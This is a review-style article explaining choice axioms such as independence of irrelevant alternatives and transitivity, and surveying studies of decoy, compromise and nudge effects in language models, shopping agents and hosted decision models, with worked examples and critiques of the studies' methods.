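# Menu effects, decoys and intransitive choices in language models

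## Choice axioms and how a language model is made to choose

Menu effects and intransitive preferences are two ways someone's choices can fail to fit a single ranking of the options. A menu effect occurs when adding or removing an option changes someone's preference between two others. Preferences are intransitive when they run in a circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Psychologists and economists have looked for both in people for more than sixty years. Researchers now run similar tests on language models, partly because common ways of measuring and training these models are based on the assumption that every option has one fixed score.

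The usual illustration is a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, which Michael Otsuka told in a comment under Bertram's *morgenbesser anecdotes* (2004). A waitress offers apple pie or blueberry pie, and Morgenbesser orders apple. She comes back to say that there is also cherry pie, and he replies, "In that case, I'll have the blueberry pie." The order is absurd because cherry pie has no bearing on whether apple is better than blueberry. Otsuka adds that the joke illustrates a principle from Kenneth Arrow's theory of voting, which concerns the preferences of a group. The versions of the principle below concern a single chooser.

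### Menus, odds and Luce's rule

A menu is the set of options offered in one choice, and P(i | S) is the probability that the chooser takes option i from menu S. The definition uses probabilities because people and language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions. A diner who chooses apple pie on two evenings out of three will sometimes switch to blueberry after cherry is added to the menu, even if the addition has no effect on the choice. A test therefore needs many choices from each menu.

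Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, is the requirement that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu. For any menus S and T that both contain i and j:

P(i | S) / P(j | S) = P(i | T) / P(j | T)

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on this idea in 1959, though his own axiom looks different at first. As *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) sets it out, the probability of taking option a from a large menu must equal the probability that the choice falls somewhere in a smaller group, times the probability of taking a when the smaller group is the whole menu. Let the smaller group be just a and b. In the large menu, the probabilities of a and b then share a factor, the chance that the choice falls on one of the two, and this factor cancels when one divides the first by the second. What remains is the odds between a and b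 in a straight choice. Luce proved that, as long as every option has some chance against every other, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive strength v such that

P(i | S) = v(i) / Σ v(j), where the sum runs over every option j in S.

If A has strength 2 and B has strength 1, A is chosen 2/3 of the time and B 1/3. If C is added with strength 1, the shares of A, B and C are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A and B are both chosen less often than before, but the odds between them are still 2 to 1.

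Regularity is the weaker requirement that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. If T contains every option in S plus others, then P(i | S) ≥ P(i | T) for each i in S. Suppose A and B are each chosen half the time, and adding C raises A's share from 0.50 to 0.60. This violates both regularity and IIA. Under IIA, the odds between existing options stay constant, so a new option takes share from them in proportion and none can gain. Here B's share is at most 0.40, so the odds of A over B have risen from even to at least 3 to 2.

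IIA can also fail while regularity holds, as *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) points out. In the textbook case, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. If all three options have equal strength, Luce's rule predicts that each will be chosen a third of the time. But a commuter who cares only about car or bus will still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of choosing the car over the red bus have doubled, which violates IIA, but neither is chosen more often than before, so regularity holds. Psychologists call this the similarity effect, in which a new option takes share mainly from the options it resembles.

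Nobody would call that commuter confused, and even a violation of regularity can have a good reason behind it. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, repeat an example about a diner who will order anything except the most expensive dish. If a more expensive dish is added to the menu, the diner becomes more likely to order the dish that used to be the most expensive, while still following the same rule. A menu effect does show that no fixed set of strengths, one per option, will reproduce the choices. Whether the chooser has made a mistake depends on what the extra option changed about the decision.

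### Preferences that run in a circle

Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Preferences that violate it contain a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A utility scale gives each option a number, with the preferred option always getting the higher one. No such scale can fit a cycle, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. Tversky (1969) notes in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that, for a finite set of options, a scale does exist if the preferences over all the pairs are transitive. Someone with cyclical preferences may also be open to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to them but leave them with their original option and less money.

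When answers vary, Tversky's definition is that a person prefers x to y if they pick x more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires A to beat C at least as often as the higher of the other two rates. For example, if A beats B in 70% of choices, B beats C in 80%, and A beats C in 65%, the weak form holds but the strong form fails, because it requires A to beat C in at least 80%. People behave much like this example. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues, who found little evidence against the weak form and plenty against the strong one.

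Two statistical models turn comparisons of this sort into scores, and both are common in work on language models. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option one score s and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference in scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

This is Luce's rule for a menu of two, with v = exp(s). A strength ratio of 2 to 1 corresponds to a score difference of about 0.69. Odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B two times in three and B beats C equally often, A must beat C four times in five. The model always satisfies the strong form and cannot represent a cycle. This formula is usually used in reward models, which learn from comparisons to give each of a language model's answers one score.

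In a Thurstonian model, after the psychometrician L. L. Thurstone, each option's utility is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the higher draw wins. For independent draws:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With means of 1 and 0 and a variance of 1/2 for each option, A wins 84% of the time. An option wins more than half its contests against another exactly when its mean is higher, so the weak form always holds. The strong form can fail if the variances differ, because an option with a high mean and a large variance may lose to a low-mean option more often than an option with a middling mean and a small variance does. On a larger menu, the option with the highest draw wins. Adding an option can take wins from the others but cannot give them any, so regularity holds,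 although the odds between two existing options may change slightly. A clear violation of regularity is therefore evidence against both models, at least in the versions where an option's score or distribution does not change with the menu.

### What people do

Tversky set out to produce cycles. He began with a sensible-sounding rule for hiring, in which an employer chooses the brighter of two applicants unless their IQ scores are within three points of each other, and then chooses the more experienced one. In a series of applicants who are each slightly brighter and less experienced than the one before, the rule favours each applicant over the next because their scores are so close. But it favours the last applicant over the first, because their scores are more than three points apart, so the preferences form a cycle.

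Tversky's five gambles followed the same plan. They ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of 5 dollars to an 11 in 24 chance of 4 dollars, in steps of one twenty-fourth and 25 cents. The cards showed the chances as sectors of a disc, so the students couldn't calculate exact expected values. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who seemed to show the pattern. Each chose 20 times between every pair over five weekly sessions, with the left-right position randomized. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by his test. One student chose the higher payoff 75% to 85% of the time between neighbouring gambles, but preferred the 5-dollar gamble to the 4-dollar one only 15% of the time. Another described this habit in an interview afterwards and, when asked whether it might lead to intransitivities, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

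The result became a classic, but its statistical analysis has not held up well. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, report that when Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with the correct distribution, only one of the violations remained significant. They also object to the test itself, using the example of a professor who teaches in three buildings on three days and always meets a student at whichever of two places is nearer to that day's classroom. Her ranking of the meeting places is transitive on any one day, but her choices over the term form a cycle, with each place chosen over the next two-thirds of the time. For any mixture of transitive rankings, P(x beats y) + P(y beats z) − P(x beats z) cannot exceed 1. Regenwetter and colleagues checked 107 data sets, each pooled across many people, against limits of this kind. Twelve fell outside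 the limits, only four of them significantly, which is about what chance alone would give.

However, a Bayesian reanalysis by Myung and colleagues supported Tversky, although it left mixtures of this kind out of the comparison. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed pairs of lotteries to bring out cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after considering explanations in which people are noisy but transitive. Cycles in human choice appear to be real but uncommon, and experimenters seem to need specially designed options to find them.

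Menu effects have a longer and messier record. In 1977 Luce could still write that regularity was the one general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted. In 1982 Huber and colleagues found a violation using a decoy, an option added to change the choice between the others. They gave 153 business students choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, each described on two attributes. One option, the target, was better on the first attribute, and its competitor was better on the second. The decoy was worse than the target overall but not worse than the competitor on both attributes. Almost nobody picked the decoy, but adding it moved choices towards the target, which is called the attraction effect.

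The size of the decoy effect depended heavily on the design. Between groups of students, the share choosing one of the cars rose from 44% without a decoy to 66% with one. When 93 students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, the within-person comparison showed a smaller difference, 56% with a decoy and 53% without. Huber and colleagues attributed the smaller difference to students repeating their earlier answers. That is plausible, but the within-person result was also only marginally significant once they counted a switch to the decoy as a switch away from the target.

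Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found a related effect that doesn't require an inferior option. When people are choosing between an expensive, high-quality brand B and a cheaper, plainer brand C, adding a still cheaper and plainer brand D puts C in the middle, and C tends to gain on B. This compromise effect violates IIA. It violates regularity only if C's share of all choices rises, which is far from certain because D competes most directly with C. Simonson explains both effects by proposing that people who are unsure of their preferences look for reasons to choose an option, such as that it is clearly better than a decoy or that it is in the middle. Both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others.

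Doubts about the attraction effect grew from 2014, when Frederick and colleagues, and separately Yang and Lynn, found it mainly in stylised tasks that gave the attributes as numbers. It tended to disappear when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. Defenders replied that the failed studies had not met known conditions for the effect, for example because people already strongly preferred one of the options. In 2021, Trendl and colleagues ran a test with films that met all of those conditions and found an effect of zero.

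Pictures can produce the effect, though. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, showed about 1,500 people photographs of olive oil bottles, where a bigger bottle cost more. With no decoy, 42.5% chose the big bottle. When a second big bottle was shown at the same price but only partly full, 69.9% chose the full one. Adding a half-empty small bottle instead raised the full small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%. These percentages exclude the 24 people who chose a decoy. Even if all 24 had seen the big decoy, including them would lower the big bottle's share only to about 66%. With attributes that have no natural order, such as colour, the effect reversed, and the decoy made people less likely to choose the option it resembled. The effect is small outside the laboratory. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment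 choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases at a British supermarket chain and found a shift of roughly 1%, though they had to infer what was on the shelf from what other shoppers bought that day.

The human benchmark for the attraction effect varies with how the options are presented, which matters when comparing a language model with it. A prompt that lists two products, each with a price and a quality score, uses the format in which people show the effect most readily.

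### Getting a choice out of a language model

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Researchers make it choose by writing a forced-choice prompt, which contains a question, options with labels such as A and B, and an instruction to reply with only one label.

A researcher can turn the reply into a probability in two ways. The first is to take the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" and rescale them to sum to one. This is exact and takes little compute, but it can mislead when the model puts most of its probability on other tokens. If "A" has 3%, "B" has 1% and the openings of various refusals share the remaining 96%, the rescaled probability of A is 75%, even though the model would almost always refuse. The second way is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. A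 researcher needs nearly 400 answers per menu to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.50 to 0.60. Counting is often the only option, because some companies do not release token probabilities. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The label's probability is then close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has usually determined the choice, so the researcher has to sample the whole reply, reasoning included.

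A language model computes a raw score z for every token. It then samples a token with probability exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens, where T is a setting called temperature. This is Luce's rule again, with strengths exp(z/T), so the model obeys IIA by construction for the tokens that might follow one fixed prompt. But adding an option changes the prompt, and the model recomputes every score, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the odds between "A" and "B" stay the same.

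Temperature also changes how large an effect looks. Odds of 3 to 2 at T = 1 become 9 to 4 at T = 0.5, and at T = 0 the model always gives the label with the higher score. If a decoy raises the probability of choosing an option from 0.45 to 0.55 at T = 1, then at T = 0 it takes the option from never chosen to always chosen. A much larger shift at T = 1, from 0.60 to 0.90, disappears at T = 0 because the model always chooses the option with or without the decoy. Two studies of the same model at different temperatures can therefore report menu effects of different strengths and both be correct.

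Position bias is the tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. The standard remedy is to ask the question in both orders and average the results. If a model picks tea over coffee with probability 0.9 when tea comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6. At T = 0, the same model always picks whichever drink comes first, so the average is 0.5. With three options, there are six orders to average over. A study that only adds a decoy at the end of the list changes the positions as well as the menu, so it can't separate their effects.

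A forced choice also gives no way to express indifference. Regenwetter and colleagues criticize experiments on people for this reason. When someone has no real preference, the choice probabilities sit near one half, and small samples then produce meaningless cycles. The same problem arises with a model whose answers depend only on the position of the options. Models are easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can ask each question in a fresh conversation, whereas Tversky had to mix in filler gambles so that students would not remember their earlier choices. However, repeating one prompt captures only the randomness of the sampling. Rewording the question can change the probabilities themselves, so a careful test also varies the wording.

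The meaning of an axiom violation depends on the options. A model that picks between two televisions is usually choosing in place of a customer, and a good answer depends on whose tastes the prompt describes. Choices between gambles can be judged by expected value, but the model neither wins nor loses anything, and its training text probably includes accounts of the classic experiments. In classification, the options are labels, such as "positive", "negative" and "neutral" for a film review. Adding the label "mixed" should take more choices from "neutral" than from "positive", much as a blue bus takes riders from a red one. In this case, a violation of IIA reflects the overlap between the labels' meanings.

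Another kind of choice concerns values, such as which of two outcomes a model would rather bring about, or whether a user's privacy should give way to a stranger's safety. These choices matter most for judging how a model might act, but much of the evidence on menu effects and cycles comes from the other kinds. A researcher could build a decoy for a moral choice by listing a plan to save all 100 people in a village, a plan to save only 90 of them, and a plan to save a different village. The plan to save 90 is the decoy, because it is plainly worse than saving all 100. Only a test on such choices can show whether a model that responds to an overpriced wine would also respond to this decoy.

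## Decoys: adding an option that is worse than one already there

Most decoy experiments on language models concern job applicants or consumer products. They mostly follow the design that Huber and colleagues used on business students. The model chooses on behalf of an employer or a shopper, so the results are only indirect evidence of what the model itself would favour.

### A decoy trial with three nurses

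Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters. In one task, the model has to hire a nurse. The prompt describes two qualifications as equally important and lists each candidate's years of experience in both.

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
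| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The competitor has the same years of experience as the target, but with the two qualifications swapped, so a recruiter who follows the instructions has no reason to favour either. The decoy has a year less than the target on both qualifications. It has less experience than the competitor in clinical decision-making but more in patient care, so only the target is better than the decoy on both.

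The control condition offers just the target and the competitor. The treatment condition offers all three candidates, and the effect is the change in how often the model picks the target:

effect = P(target | target, competitor, decoy) − P(target | target, competitor)

A positive effect violates regularity, but this strict measure misses some real shifts. Suppose the target and competitor each get 50% in the control, and adding the decoy changes the shares to 48% for the target, 40% for the competitor and 12% for the decoy. The odds move from even to 6 to 5 in the target's favour, which violates IIA, but the effect is −2 points because both options lose share to the decoy.

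Valkanova and Yordanov listed the candidates in all six orders and averaged the results. For GPT-3.5 they used the probabilities of the answer letters. These probabilities were not available for GPT-4, so they collected 100 answers in each order at temperature 1, for a total of 600.

The effect was positive for GPT-3.5 in all six jobs tested, which ranged from welder to social psychologist. For GPT-4, it was larger on average and statistically significant in five of the six. With 600 answers per menu and a target chosen about 50% of the time without the decoy, a rise of about 7.5 percentage points is significant at the 1% level.

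The results depend strongly on the order of the candidates, which the averages don't show. In any one order, GPT-4 often chose the same candidate almost every time. In one order of the nurse task, adding the decoy raised the target's share from close to zero to almost one. An average effect for GPT-4 therefore partly reflects how many orders the decoy flipped the answer in. Flips were also easy to produce because the target and the competitor have nine years of experience each, and a small influence can decide between equal candidates. The decoy might have no effect if one candidate were clearly better.

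### Moving the decoy around

The exception for GPT-4 was the mechanical engineer role, where it showed no decoy effect. The qualifications were a degree and years of experience with design software. The target had a PhD and three years, the competitor had a bachelor's degree and six years, and the decoy had a master's degree and two years. When Valkanova and Yordanov gave the decoy a PhD as well, the target's share rose significantly.

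They found this by trying the third candidate at every combination of the two qualifications. A candidate who was worse than the target on both generally helped the target, one who was worse than the competitor on both helped the competitor, and one who was worse than both candidates made little difference. People respond to decoys in roughly the same way. When both qualifications were years of experience, the decoy worked best if it was worse than the target on both, but when one was a degree, it worked best if it had the same degree as the target.

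The maps also include phantom decoys, which are better than the target but unavailable, in this case stronger candidates who lacked a work permit. In people, a phantom decoy can shift choices towards the option most similar to it. The models showed this effect less consistently than the ordinary attraction effect.

GPT-4 also showed clear signs of the compromise effect, and GPT-3.5 showed weaker ones. The share choosing the target, a nurse with three years of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, rose when the third nurse had one year of clinical decision-making and eight of patient care. In that list, no nurse is worse than another on both counts, but the target falls between two nurses whose experience is less balanced.

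Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for four effects: attraction, compromise, similarity and repulsion, in which a decoy makes the option that beats it less likely to be chosen. They found all four, although the models' maps of where each effect occurs differed somewhat from human ones. Their one-page abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size. Because attraction and repulsion are opposites, a study that tests only one decoy position can find either effect, or neither, depending on the position.

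Irrelevant details such as gender also mattered. Valkanova and Yordanov gave the target and competitor different genders by changing "their" to "his" or "her", then varied the decoy's gender. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when the two had the same gender. A decoy that didn't share the target's gender always shared the competitor's, so the result may reflect either match. In two of the jobs, adding a worse male candidate lowered a female target's chances. With GPT-4, the decoy's gender made no difference on average, though it seemed to matter in half the jobs.

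Decoys could appear in a recruiter's software by accident. In Valkanova and Yordanov's example, an applicant's old CV is still on file beside the new one. The old CV is worse than the new one in every respect, but no other applicant's CV clearly beats it. An applicant who knew about the effect could also create a decoy by submitting a fake, slightly weaker CV.

Valkanova and Yordanov added a long passage to the prompt that named the decoy effect, explained it with an example, and advised the recruiter to compare candidates in pairs and ignore anyone who was worse than another candidate on everything. Averaged over the six jobs, this warning did not significantly change the effect in either model. With GPT-4, it reduced or even reversed the effect for two jobs and slightly increased it for the other four.

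That is weaker evidence against warnings than it seems. With six jobs to compare, only a large and consistent change could have reached significance. The model also still had to answer with a single letter, so it had no room to write out the comparisons recommended in the warning.

### Does tuning create the effect?

A language model is first trained to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which is called pretraining. Developers then usually train it on examples of requests and good responses (instruction tuning), and often on people's judgements of its answers. If decoys don't affect the choices of pretrained models but do affect those of tuned models, the later training may be the cause.

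Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared models before and after these stages. The models chose between frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating. In one example, one phone costs 130 dollars and has a quality of 40, and another costs 350 dollars and has a quality of 60. The decoy costs 438 dollars and also has a quality of 60, so only the 350-dollar phone is clearly better. The target was the more expensive of the two original options in half of the comparisons and the cheaper one in the rest. They used four wordings and every order of the options, and calculated the effect as Valkanova and Yordanov did.

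| Model | Training | Effect, dearer target | Effect, cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | Pretrained | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction-tuned | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | Human feedback added | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Pretrained | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction-tuned | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | Pretrained | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 0.24 | −0.03 |

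Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies biases. Their results for the two other biases they tested clearly support this. For example, the score for the certainty effect, an extra preference for a sure gain over a risky one, rose from 0.00 in DaVinci to 0.67 in DaVinci-003. The decoy results are much more mixed. Of the eight scores for tuned models, three are clearly positive, two are close to zero and three are negative.

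DaVinci's negative scores, −0.15 and −0.17, are about what position bias alone would produce, because the model almost always chose whichever option came last. A model that always chooses the last option picks the target half the time when there are two options and a third of the time when there are three, averaged over all orders, so its score is 1/3 − 1/2, or about −0.17, whatever the options are. Most of the rise in score from DaVinci to DaVinci-003 could therefore come from choices starting to depend on the options' content. Only the part above zero, up to 0.08 for cheaper targets, looks like an attraction effect, and it was significant for only some of the products.

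Flan-T5's −0.18 has a different cause. Without a decoy, it chose the target, the more expensive option, nearly every time, so the target's share had almost no room to rise. With the decoy added, it sometimes chose the decoy, which cost even more and was no better in quality. That choice is a mistake if only price and quality matter, but it isn't an attraction effect.

That leaves two comparisons that are good evidence that tuning caused the effect: Mistral-Instruct with more expensive targets, up from 0.03 to 0.24, and Flan-T5 with cheaper targets, up from −0.15 to 0.20. Even in these two, the measurements differ slightly, because Itzhak and colleagues scored the pretrained models by the probability of each answer, after a correction, and the tuned models by the answer they wrote.

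GPT-4 had the largest decoy score, 0.38 for more expensive targets, against 0.05 for cheaper ones. In the same format, DaVinci-003 scored 0.00 and 0.03. OpenAI never released GPT-4 in its pretrained form, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of that score came from tuning.

Some of the effect with products might also be sensible. If a shop charges 438 dollars for one phone of quality 60 and 350 dollars for another of the same quality, a shopper who knows little about phones might reasonably infer that the second is a bargain. This explanation is harder to apply to the nurses, because a third applicant's record gives no obvious information about which of the other two is better.

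### Have the models simply read the experiments?

The human experiments are more than forty years old and appear in many textbooks. A model trained on them might recognise the experiment from a list of products with prices and quality ratings, and pick the target because that matches the published result. The results would then predict little about choices that do not resemble a psychology experiment.

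One experiment outside the decoy literature shows why this worry is reasonable. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving a language model a real person's answers to more than 500 questions and asking it to respond as that person would. They then ran new studies on both the people and their twins. One study repeated an experiment in which asking people to think about accuracy had made them less inclined to share false political headlines relative to true ones. The new version used entertainment headlines and included 1,003 people.

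The reminder had no effect on the people. In the twins, rating a headline's accuracy beforehand widened the gap between their willingness to share true and false headlines by about 0.6 points on a six-point scale, which matches the published result. Knowledge of the original experiment would explain this difference between twins and people, as would a general tendency to respond more strongly than people to hints in the prompt. Consistent with the second explanation, the twins also reacted more strongly than people when the researchers asked them to write about feeling grateful or powerless.

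There are three reasons to doubt that recall fully explains decoy effects. One is that pretrained Mistral showed almost no decoy effect in either direction, even though pretraining is when a model learns from the textbooks. This isn't decisive, since a model may need tuning before what it learned affects its choices.

The maps are better evidence. Valkanova and Yordanov tried dozens of positions for the third candidate, and which of the other two gained depended on which one beat the third. No textbook lists the answers for welders with one to eight years of experience in two kinds of welding, so the models can't have memorised them case by case.

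The warning explicitly identified the decoy effect and included a worked example. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the effect because they recognised a famous experiment, naming it should have made the experiment easier to recognise and the effect stronger. On average, the effect did not get stronger. But the warning also included an instruction to resist the effect, which could have cancelled out any increase.

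A model may also have learned a more general rule, that people choose an option which plainly beats another, and may apply it to any list of options. It could have learned this from product reviews and sales pages rather than from psychology, since they often recommend an item after showing that it beats another on everything. An effect learned this way would appear in everyday use, whereas one that depends on the model recognising an experiment might not.

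An experimenter could separate these explanations by running each decoy trial in four versions, with the effect named or unnamed and the options familiar or invented. The invented options might be two unknown minerals that differ in two made-up properties, with the prompt stating whether more or less of each property is better. If the effect appeared only when the prompt named it, that would suggest the model was acting it out. If it still appeared when it was unnamed and the options were invented, that would suggest a general habit, whatever its origin. The hiring study has elements of both comparisons, but it doesn't combine them in this way, and its jobs and qualifications are all familiar.

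### How the effect compares with people's

GPT-4's 38-point rise with more expensive products is larger than any human effect in the previous section, where the maximum was 27 points. But other tuned models scored from −18 to 24 points.

These figures are also hard to compare because the students' tastes vary. Some would buy the cheap car under any circumstances and others never would, so a decoy can move only those in between. One model answering the same kind of question repeatedly has no such spread of tastes. Itzhak and colleagues also took each tuned model's most likely answer, as at a temperature of zero, which can magnify a small shift. A 38-point rise therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4's leaning changed more than the students' did.

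None of the models in the hiring and product experiments is newer than 2023. There is more recent evidence about nudges, which change how a choice looks without adding an option, for example by ticking a product in advance or labelling it as liked by other customers. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a web browser by reading pages and clicking on them. It cites a 2025 experiment by Bösch, a co-author, which found that decoys also influence the product choices of agents like these.

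Halimeh and colleagues had 3,600 agents shop for six groceries each, choosing between two products for each item. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Half of the agents in each group saw one product promoted and half saw the other, so agents that ignored the nudge would pick the promoted product 50% of the time on average. Without step-by-step reasoning, the agents kept a preselected product 92% of the time and chose a product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction 96% of the time. They responded more strongly than the people in the experiment that this one was modelled on.

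Two other papers offer similar evidence. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and included a human comparison group. The models reacted far more strongly than people did to ratings, prices and persuasive messages. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) adapted a human decision task for leading models and found that nudges affected their choices.

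These results are weaker evidence about decoys than they might appear. Ratings and labels for high customer satisfaction are evidence that a product is good, and an agent with no other information should probably follow them. A decoy usually provides no evidence about the other options, so a model could respond to ratings far more than people do and still respond to decoys about as much as they do.

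The largest of these studies has the same problem. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) ran 140,000 trials in which 12 models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product. The prompt described the shopper's situation, such as replacing a worn-out item or buying a small treat. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the description suggested pleasure rather than practicality. People shift in the same direction, and a good shopping assistant should too, because a customer's wish for a treat is evidence about which version they would prefer.

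Sun and colleagues then checked whether the models changed their choices for the same reasons as people. People are thought to care less about price and more about quality when they shop for pleasure, but only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. Similar choices can therefore have different causes in people and models, so theories of human attention may not explain a model's decoy effect. Sun and colleagues also found that the descriptions had the most influence where the model was otherwise undecided. This may be true of decoys too, and it fits the effects that Valkanova and Yordanov found with two evenly matched candidates.

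### Whether reasoning reduces it

A model might resist decoys better if it reasons in writing first. If it compared the nurses in pairs, the comparisons would show that the decoy is worse than the target. The model could then drop the decoy and choose between the original two.

Writing out its reasoning could also make a model more susceptible to decoys. Simonson's participants tended to show a stronger attraction effect when they expected to justify their choice, and a model that writes out its reasoning is producing a justification. It can easily justify choosing the target by saying that it beats the decoy on both counts, which isn't true of the competitor. Whether reasoning reduces the effect may depend on whether the model uses this comparison to discard the decoy or to argue for the target.

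Halimeh and colleagues ran their shopping agents with reasoning off and on, and found that reasoning weakened only one of the two nudges. It lowered the share of choices that kept the preselected product from 92% to 86%, but the share that followed the customer satisfaction label rose from 96% to 98%. The effects varied widely between models. Reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of keeping the preselected product from 84% to 48%, the rate expected of an agent that ignores the preselection. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label 91% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it.

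*Nudging Decision Models* (2026) reports results for three *decision models*, which choose among fixed options without generating text. They chose the preselected option in 97.5% to 99.9% of cases and the socially endorsed option in 75% to 96%.

These figures may mean that reasoning makes a model rely more on information about which option is better. That would explain why reasoning weakens the effect of a preselected box, which gives little information about which milk is better, and strengthens the effect of a satisfaction label, which gives some. If so, reasoning should also weaken the effect of decoys, since a worse option usually gives no information about the other two. But Sun and colleagues found that reasoning did not reliably make models less sensitive to the shopper's situation and sometimes made them more sensitive. Neither they nor Halimeh and colleagues tested a decoy.

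The closest evidence on decoys themselves comes from Xie and colleagues, who asked GPT models not only to choose but also to make suggestions and write out the pros and cons of each option, as an ordinary user might ask them to. The models' answers still depended on what else was on the menu. Writing about the options before choosing gives a model more room to consider them than a one-letter answer does, though it is not the same as the long reasoning of current models.

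## How any added option shifts the odds between the others

Experimenters add a decoy to push a choice in a particular direction. An option added without that aim, such as an unrelated label at the end of a list, also changes the odds between the existing options. Most of the evidence comes from models sorting texts into categories, but two other studies had models choose investment portfolios and recommend films.

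### Why the scores change

Softmax is the formula, described earlier, that turns a model's scores into probabilities by Luce's rule. Suppose a model scored each option separately, reading the question and that option but none of the others. The odds between A and B, as Li and Wang (2026), in *Jeva*, point out, would depend only on their own scores:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = (g(A) − g(B)) / T

Here g is an option's score and T is the temperature. No other option appears in the formula, so adding one cannot change the odds.

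Language models usually process all the options together, because the whole list is in the prompt. Attention updates the model's representation of one token using information from others, so the text of every option can influence the score for "A". Softmax still gives odds between A and B that depend only on their two scores, but adding another option can change both scores.

Li and Wang give a worked example using the design of Jeva, their decision model, which represents the question and each option as vectors. In the example, the question is (1, 0), A is (0.8, 0.6) and B is (0.8, −0.6). An option's score is its dot product with the question, so A and B tie at 0.8. Before the final scoring, Jeva adds one-twentieth of a weighted average of the options to the question vector. If the third option is (0.6, 0.8), it gets about 12% of the weight and tilts the question vector slightly towards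 A, which then beats B by about 0.006. If the third option is (0.6, −0.8), the tilt is towards B, which wins by the same margin. In both cases the third option scores well below A and B. Although the margin is tiny, a model that always returns the highest-scoring option would switch its answer from A to B when the third option changed.

Jeva also shows that menu effects and position bias are different problems. Its weighted average does not depend on the order of the options, and none of its answers changed when Li and Wang reordered them, but it can prefer A on one menu and B on another. Unlike Jeva, many models are also sensitive to order. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, reversed the options in 1,700 exam questions for Jev 1.14, a commercial decision model, and 409 answers changed. Its accuracy barely changed, because 113 correct answers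 became wrong and 120 wrong ones became correct. An experiment that adds an option must therefore also control for position.

### The Jev experiment

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, did this with an earlier version, Jev 1.13. Jev takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. Unlike a chat model, it doesn't write anything. Rajput and colleagues pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses, materials and analysis before measuring anything. They made 299,463 calls to Jev in October 2026, for a total of $6.79.

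The texts were messages to a bank, requests to a digital assistant and news stories, and Jev had to label each by subject. For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label Jev favoured most in a preliminary run. For a message about a missing card, A might be "lost or stolen card" and B "card arrival". The main analysis covers the 647 of the 2,500 texts where A and B each received at least 5% in that run, so it describes Jev's closer decisions.

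The outcome is the log of the odds between A and B:

L = ln((P(A) + 0.005) / (P(B) + 0.005))

The small constant is needed because Jev rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.01 and often returns zero. The shift is L with option C on the menu minus L without it, averaged over orders with A before B and orders with B before A. A shift of 0.2 nats multiplies the odds by 1.22, which turns 50:50 into 55:45, and a shift of 1 nat multiplies them by 2.7.

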